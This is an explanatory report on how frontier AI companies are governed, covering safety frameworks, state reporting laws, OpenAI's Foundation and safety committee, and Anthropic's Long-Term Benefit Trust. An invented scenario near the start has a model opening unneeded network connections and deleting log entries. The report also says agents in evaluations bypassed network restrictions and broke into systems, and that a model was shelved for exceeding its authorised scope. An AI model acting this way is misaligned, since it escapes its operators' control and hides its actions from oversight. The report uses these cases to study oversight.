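# Governing frontier AI companies: internal governance, national law and international institutions

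## Why authority over frontier AI companies is divided

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Laws often define the category by revenue, by a compute threshold (a number of training operations, commonly 10^26, above which a rule applies), or by both. Governing these companies means deciding what they may train, use and release, and who may overrule them. *Frontier AI Governance*, an outline of the field from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sorts the options into company, national and international levels. It describes governance as difficult partly because these systems often have unprecedented capabilities, which make their risks hard to assess in advance.

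Internal governance covers the bodies and rules that determine what a developer trains, uses and releases. These include the board of directors and its committees, the safety teams, internal audit and written policies. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The main written policy is usually a safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities or risks to the safeguards the developer will apply. Developers began to publish these voluntarily in 2023, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour. The *International AI Safety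 Report 2026* describes how they differ in where they set thresholds and how much the company promises to do. Some provide for deleting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), while others provide only for pausing development.

### A hypothetical decision

Suppose a developer is two months into training its next model. An automated monitor, which scans records of the model's behaviour during training exercises, flags a few hundred coding tasks in which the model tried to open network connections it did not need. In some of them, it deleted the log entries afterwards. Nobody outside the company has been harmed. Halting the run would idle the company's most expensive hardware while a rival prepares a release. This case is invented, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's evaluations bypassed network restrictions and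 broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Whoever decides about the run must also decide about an earlier snapshot of the same model, which the company's engineers already use to write code and launch experiments. This is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and wider permissions, such as access to private code or the ability to start training runs.

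The safety team sees an alert first and can interpret it with the least help because it has the logs and the people who built the monitor, but it may well lack the power to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which exists when someone can monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop it. An engineer may be able to stop a training run with one command, but the company's rules determine whether she may do so over the head of research's objection. In 2024, research on corporate governance at AI labs still consisted largely of open questions about such rules, including whether a risk or ethics committee should have the power to block a model's deployment and perhaps even its training.

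Directors have the formal power to overrule or replace the chief executive, and in a public benefit corporation they may weigh the public purpose against losing months. But they depend on managers for the evidence, and even senior managers of a large company do not know everything that happens in it. A board that receives a two-page summary of the alert needs direct access to the safety team and enough technical knowledge to ask what the summary leaves out.

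A state agency would probably learn of the episode late and in little detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, in the versions that Kwon and Casper examined in January 2026, both require large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks they have assessed from internal use. If the episode counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law gives officials the underlying evaluation data or an independent way to verify the company's account. To act on the training run, the agency would need the raw logs, staff who can interpret them, an express power to suspend training and a penalty large enough to matter. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), an assessment of AI governance arrangements, states that no institution could compel a frontier lab to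 modify, delay or withdraw a deployment, and that SB 53 created reporting duties without authority over deployment. Training happens before deployment and is even further from official control.

A national agency could in principle obtain more information from a company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that the department can send a request only to a company it knows to be covered, but when a system has never been released outside the company, the company itself holds the facts needed to establish coverage. The bill's prohibition also applies only to releases outside the developer's custody, so it would not cover such a system. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem by getting involved earlier. The Nuclear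 Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing.

An international body would need all of this and the consent of the state where the data centre stands. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, publishes assessments and warnings, but these do not halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent for such consent in the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Even with inspectors in place, member states would have to impose any sanction.

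### The case for leaving decisions to the company

Much of the case rests on timing. The monitor raises its alert within hours, whereas a quarterly summary may arrive after the run has ended. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes, connects to new tools and uses for new tasks every day through February. By March its capabilities may have shifted substantially, even though no single change met the company's own criteria for disclosure. An outside official who relies on periodic reports is therefore judging an earlier version of the system.

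Detailed rules from outside may also fail to prevent the harms they target. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for prescriptive standards, which require regulators to know in advance which actions are right. In their example, an AI model banned from using racial variables can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may even keep developers from finding the problem.

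Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. In June 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson said that safe and reliable systems were critical to the company's business model, and that 92% of the Fortune 500 used its tools and would not do so if the models were unsafe (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* acknowledges that several labs have delayed or restricted deployments after internal evaluations. This is evidence of self-restraint, but it concerns products that customers were about to see. Customers would not see the alert in the training run, so they could not complain about it.

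### The case against

The usual economic argument for regulation is that firms tend to do too little to prevent harm to other people. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, apply this argument even to industries with good reasons to be careful. A food company that poisons its customers will soon go out of business, but investigators often cannot trace contamination to a particular plant, which weakens the incentive to prevent it. If the model in the hypothetical run later helped someone attack a hospital's network, the harm to patients would not appear in the developer's budget.

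Competition makes this worse. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes an industry with opaque safety practices, where competition rewards speed at the expense of thorough safety work. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company can slow only itself, so one that pauses alone may lose years of work and leave the world no safer. They also cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments on that scale make any long pause expensive, even if a company's leaders think the evidence justifies one.

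On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known statement of the problem from inside the industry. Less than two weeks earlier, Computer Weekly reported, sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul, including a promise not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The signatories of the letter did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight. They wrote that the companies held much non-public information about capabilities, safeguards and risks, with weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower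 law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, to support open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee of board members and company safety leaders. Both are internal, but the signatories wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company.

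The letter is first-hand testimony about contracts and incentives, but it is limited as evidence because six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names and it identifies no particular hazard that a company concealed. California has since enacted part of what the signatories wanted. Kwon and Casper report that SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. The engineer who saw the alert would still have to recognise its legal significance and accept some risk to her career.

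### Management-based regulation

Legislators who accept both arguments can use management-based regulation, which draws on the company's knowledge without simply trusting the company. It requires a company to write and follow its own risk plan instead of prescribing the safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The voluntary frameworks informed both those laws and the European Union's rules. Management-based regulation and its known weaknesses long predate frontier AI.

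Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Management-based rules govern planning, technology standards govern acting (for example, by requiring a particular filter), and performance standards govern output (for example, by limiting emissions). Performance standards work when an agency can measure results cheaply, and technology standards work when firms are similar and their methods are stable. Where neither condition holds, regulating planning may be the best option. Frontier AI seems to meet neither condition, because the outcome that matters most is a rare catastrophe, which nobody can measure beforehand, and training methods change within months.

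Whether a firm plans honestly depends on its payoffs. Let Cp be the cost of planning and M the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after it has planned, and E(M) is the value it expects beforehand. Without regulation, the firm plans if E(M) − Cp > 0 and then acts if M > 0. The state can add an expected penalty P1 for failing to plan and an expected penalty P2 for planning but not acting. A firm that has planned will then act if M > −P2, meaning that acting costs it less than the penalty would.

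A duty to plan is enough when companies expect planning to waste money but would find the resulting changes profitable. Massachusetts relied on this when it required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up reduction plans without requiring them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of the facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had planned. Coglianese and Lazer consider it more common that neither planning nor acting on the plan is profitable. The agency must then be able to judge and enforce both. Stopping a training run is probably an example of this second case, since the company bears the whole cost of the delay and outsiders receive most of the benefit.

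Requiring firms to act on what they find, without also monitoring how they plan, can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will save it $1 million. The study's expected value is $100,000, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value falls to −$100,000, and the firm prefers not to do the study. A developer that must halt training whenever its monitor detects concealment has the same reason to build a less sensitive monitor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarises a similar argument by Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, that the high cost of pausing invites superficial compliance. He recommends an internal audit team, separate from the people who run the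 controls, to check whether the company keeps its own commitments.

The record from other industries is mixed. In the late 1990s American regulators began to require meat, poultry and fish processors to analyse their own hazards, set limits at critical points in production and keep records. Salmonella in the products that the US Department of Agriculture sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Yet when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. Its inspectors, who were always present in the plants, could tell whether a plant was following its plan but mostly lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was sound. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing every plan might take up to five more years. The FDA visited each fish processor once a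 year and inspected a single product line. In about half the cases the line was not running, so inspectors reviewed the paperwork instead.

Even the good results should be read with care because, as Coglianese and Lazer caution, they are before-and-after comparisons that don't control for other causes. Massachusetts gave its planning law part of the credit for an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average. The cases do establish that the regulator needs to be able to see the planning, the skill to judge it, and penalties that make neglect more expensive than compliance.

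Frontier AI eases one of these difficulties. A federal chemical-safety rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, whereas only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, so a small staff could read every plan and perhaps approve each one before it took effect. Expertise is arguably harder to find than staff. Private auditors could supply some of it, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the agency then has to watch the auditor as well. Coglianese and Crum favour the management-based approach for AI, but insist that it depends on continuous vigilance by a firm's own managers and engineers. Those managers and engineers are under the commercial pressure that the 2024 signatories described.

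### Four questions

In the hypothetical case, the company set the rule by writing its own framework, though a statute may require it to have a framework and follow it. It matters a good deal whether the company can change the rule during the training run.

Sharing raw logs on the day of the alert and sharing a confidential summary three months later both count as disclosure, but only someone who receives the logs could still affect the run.

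Whether someone can act as a check on a frontier AI company depends on who appoints and pays them, what they may examine, and what happens if they disagree with the company. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything.

Someone who can block a public release may be unable to stop training or internal deployment, and a power that exists on paper may fail in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask for a named decision-maker, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has either used or tested under independent observation. If the stop has been neither used nor tested, they would accept a plain admission of that.

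## OpenAI: a foundation, a safety committee and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' profits from it. In 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. OpenAI then changed the plan "after engagement and prompting" by both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

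On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced the revised version, a recapitalisation that replaced capped interests with ordinary shares in a new company. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation.

### Who owns the company and who controls it

The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company but chooses its entire board. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at closing at 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If the Foundation had only ordinary shares, the other shareholders could together outvote it. Its control comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by Bonta's office and OpenAI, sets out the rights attached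 to that stock. The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them.

The word "sole" applies only to the Foundation's right to appoint directors. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had pressed the attorneys general over the restructuring, therefore describes the Foundation's right to fire them as non-exclusive. If that is correct, other shareholders might be able to vote out a director the Foundation wanted to keep, although only the Foundation could name the successor.

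Class N stock also gives the Foundation vetoes. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for some share issues, to create other stock that votes on directors. All these rights last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up.

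So a great deal depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including the chair, Bret Taylor, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven of the eight were also directors of the PBC. The exception was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who attended the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says that shared directors avoid fragmented governance. This argument has some merit, because a separate board of outsiders would know less about the business and would hear about problems later. But the overlap means that most of the Foundation's directors are judging their own conduct when they ask whether the PBC's directors have neglected the mission.

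Both attorneys general asked for slightly more separation within a year. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the PBC's board. The OpenAI Foundation reached two in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, to its own board and made him an observer at the PBC. California required that at least one "current" director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, a new recruit doesn't count, and someone who sat on both boards had to leave the PBC's. OpenAI seems to have understood it that way, since it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving on that board alone. Christiano's appointment adds an independent member to the Foundation's board, but does not by itself reduce the number of people who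 serve on both boards.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant (a right to buy stock at a set price) that will give it significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, its shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. OpenAI presents the link as a benefit, because a more valuable company funds more charity. The link also means that a director who votes to delay a product may be reducing the Foundation's endowment.

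Some critics wanted the stake to be larger. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares. A stake that large would have given the Foundation more money to spend on its mission, but every delay would also have cost it more.

### The Safety and Security Committee

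The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the body with direct power over models. When the board created it in May 2024, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September, and a board resolution of 15 September 2024 set out the authority that the California agreement now preserves.

The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, in the development and deployment of models. It can require mitigation measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

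The committee belongs to the Foundation, while the PBC builds and sells the models, so the two organisations agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If the committee objects to a planned release, it can tell the PBC what to change or tell it to stop, and the contract obliges the PBC to comply. If managers went ahead anyway, the Foundation could sue on the contract or replace the PBC's directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. If the Foundation's board did nothing, an attorney general could go to court. Each of these steps takes longer than the one before it, and they might come too late because a company can release a model in an afternoon.

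The committee's authority over a training run like the one in the hypothetical case is less clear. Its oversight includes model development, and a broad reading of the approval right would cover training and internal deployment. But the only stop either attorney general describes is a halt to "the release of models or AI systems", and the phrase "up to and including" suggests that this is the strongest measure they had in mind. The committee could make a respectable legal argument for stopping training, but no sentence plainly grants it that power.

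The committee's knowledge depends heavily on what managers tell the PBC's board. Kolter may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional material they get on safety and security. A warning that managers never sent to the directors wouldn't reach him this way. But the Foundation can also ask for access to the PBC's employees, research and models when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's own board settles any disagreement about what it needs. A determined committee could use that right to have engineers show it the logs.

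### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. In return, OpenAI accepted the following conditions.

| Subject | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and profit | On safety and security issues, PBC directors may consider only the mission | The same rule, in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |
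| Safety and Security Committee | Stays with the Foundation and can halt releases | The same, plus the contractual approval right and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Directors on the Foundation board only | At least two within a year, including the committee's chair | The chair and at least one other "current" director within a year |
| Notice to the attorney general | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new PBC mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California |
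| Regular contact | No schedule in the announcement | Senior PBC staff quarterly, members of a Foundation committee twice a year |
| Public reporting | No requirement in the announcement | A report on progress toward the mission at least once a year |
| Disputes | No procedure in the announcement | San Francisco Superior Court, with no fixed penalty |

The rule on safety and profit is the most unusual of these. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation weigh profit against purpose, and courts rarely second-guess how they do it, but OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all when deciding safety and security issues. This protects cautious directors, who can point to the charter if investors object.

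It is less effective against a director who wants to go ahead. Someone first has to decide whether a question concerns safety and security or just ordinary product timing. The mission is also very broad. A director who believes that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival gets ahead can vote for an early release and truthfully report that she considered only the mission.

California's agreement binds both sides until both consent in writing to end it. It sets no fine, and a breach does not automatically undo the recapitalisation. To enforce it, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken a term, and then ask for an order. But Bonta reserved all his rights and made his non-objection conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so a serious misstatement might let his office reopen the whole transaction. California filed suit in November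 2026, after that year's incidents with AI agents.

Critics of the arrangement doubt that two law offices can supervise a frontier developer without technical staff, and the terms partly support this concern. The Foundation must pay for experts whom California's attorney general hires, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. These include a change of control but not the release of a dangerous model. For the original review, Jennings retained outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis, who could judge whether the nonprofit was getting fair value for its assets but were not obvious choices for interpreting a model's evaluation results. The quarterly meetings help because officials can question senior staff and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations, but asking the right questions will depend on expertise that the agreement does not pay for.

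### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had already used its greatest power once, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nobody seriously disputed its legal right to dismiss him. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors were pressing for his return. Altman was back in under a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Former directors testified about the decision at a trial in 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

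The board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff work for a replacement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This is a little unfair to the directors who tried to use that control in November 2023, though the outcome supports his conclusion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* says OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since that month, if not earlier.

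A board in the same position today would have some advantages. The committee can hold back one model without removing anybody, which is much less likely to provoke a mass resignation. Its members could cite the mission-only rule, and two attorneys general have endorsed the committee's authority. But employees can still leave, and they now hold ordinary shares with no cap on the gains. Investors still have as much leverage because the company needs their money. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

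### Musk v. OpenAI and the right to enforce the mission

If the directors fail to protect the mission, someone else has to be able to do it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, tried to do so as a donor by suing in 2024, alleging that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the restructuring reversed (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

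On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, an advisory jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

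The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors. It does show how hard it is for a donor to police a charity that changes gradually, because the time to sue may run out before the change looks serious enough to justify a lawsuit. Musk was also an awkward champion for the mission because he owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a rival. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that he promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

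The attorneys general are the main enforcers, unless an appeal changes this. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts that operate in the state. Members of the public have no evident right to enforce the California agreement, since its terms apply only to the two parties. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may take less interest in OpenAI or have less money to spend on overseeing it.

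### What a public listing would change

Altman said in October 2025 that a stock-market listing was the most likely path for OpenAI. In July 2026 the company added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible listing in 2027. A funding round that November valued the company at $1.25 trillion.

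A stock market listing alone would not end the Foundation's control. Buyers of ordinary shares would have no say in appointing directors as long as the Class N stock exists. An ordinary share offering would not require 21 days' notice to California.

However, more people could sue if OpenAI went public. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations lets shareholders sue over the directors' balancing duty if together they hold 2% of the stock, which is $25 billion at the November valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Most of the new shareholders would probably be more interested in suing over a fall in the share price, so the extra lawsuits could easily push directors toward profit.

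Listed companies must also publish audited accounts and tell investors about material risks and events. If the committee stopped a major release, OpenAI might have to disclose that the product was late and perhaps explain why. The public would learn more than it does now, but the committee's members would know that their decision could reduce the value of both the company and the Foundation by billions within minutes of the announcement.

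### Has the committee used its power?

OpenAI calls the new structure the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. On paper the claim is reasonable, because a mission-bound owner appoints the board, a committee of that owner can veto releases, and state officials can take the matter to court. A record of the committee overruling management would make the claim much more convincing. When the two attorneys general described the committee's powers in October 2025, neither named a model it had stopped. OpenAI didn't name one in *Our structure* either, nor did the Foundation when it announced Christiano's appointment.

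In 2026 OpenAI paused some training and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions are evidence that the safety committee is effective only if the committee made them, or if managers made them because they expected it to object. Managers may learn not to propose what the committee would refuse, so its veto can have an effect without being used. An absence of recorded vetoes is therefore consistent with both an effective committee and one that approves everything.

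A dated list of the releases the committee reviewed, with the changes it required, would help to separate the two. California requires OpenAI to report annually on progress toward its mission, but the company could do this without mentioning any committee decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026 with outside assessors from four organisations, but their job is to evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring, not the committee's decisions.

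Christiano (2026), a member of the safety committee, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these figures were subjective and did not come from a precise model. He was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the problem, and he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He also thought that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee's veto remains unproven until OpenAI publishes a case of the committee using it.

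## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and a safety policy the company can rewrite

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2021. Like OpenAI, it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Instead, the Long-Term Benefit Trust does part of what the OpenAI Foundation does for OpenAI. The trust has up to five members, who own no stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors.

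When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said she thought it could happen at Anthropic.

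### How the Trust works

In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock is worth almost nothing as an investment, but it carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023) describes the arrangement, which the three helped to draft as the company's outside lawyers. The Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. By November 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust elected four of them.

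Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. No regulator or other outside body has a say. The original five included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Both had left by the end of May 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that nobody had yet replaced them, although they were the Trust's two experts on AI safety. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment, it emphasised his background in law, governance and international affairs.

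The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. A trustee could therefore ask for the logs from the hypothetical training run, but she would first have to know about the alert. The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of board actions that may materially affect the business or its organisation. A few hundred suspicious coding tasks would probably not lead to such a notice.

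The trustees could not stop the run themselves either. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to do so in the company's 2026 share filing. The trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would. Even four sympathetic directors might not be enough, because some board decisions require a supermajority, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

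Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this distance as deliberate. The company does not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expects the Trust to make sure that leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. The trustees have an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation's directors here because a delay costs the Trust nothing. But OpenAI's safety committee can block a particular release, while the Trust can only change the board, which is slower.

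### What the share filing disclosed

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement (Form S-1) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026. It made the filing public on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

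The filing describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |
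| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to the election of the other three directors, so public investors cannot elect anyone the founders oppose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore decide most questions that go to stockholders.

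The Trust also has only four of the seven board seats, so losing one would end its majority. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, warns that one of the four is "trickier" than the rest.

Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, does not mention this committee having any power like the veto that OpenAI's committee has.

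The founders can lose their control. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

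### Who can override the Trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees could also agree on a change with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time. Anthropic calls this last route a "failsafe" and says it exists because the Trust is an experiment that the company might not get right the first time.

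Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks this is the best feature of the design. In a paper that Gioino summarises, he and Idan Reiter compared Anthropic and OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the outcome they most wanted to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, because Altman stayed and the directors who had worried about safety left.

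Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to be more careful because investors could remove them. He thinks they can push the company in a certain direction, but "they can't go too far". This is a good argument for stability, but it is less reassuring about the rare case that Anthropic gave as its reason for having a Trust, in which the safe choice is very expensive and most investors object to it. If the trustees backed down in that case, they would keep their positions but protect no one. Fried acknowledges that the arrangement is untested.

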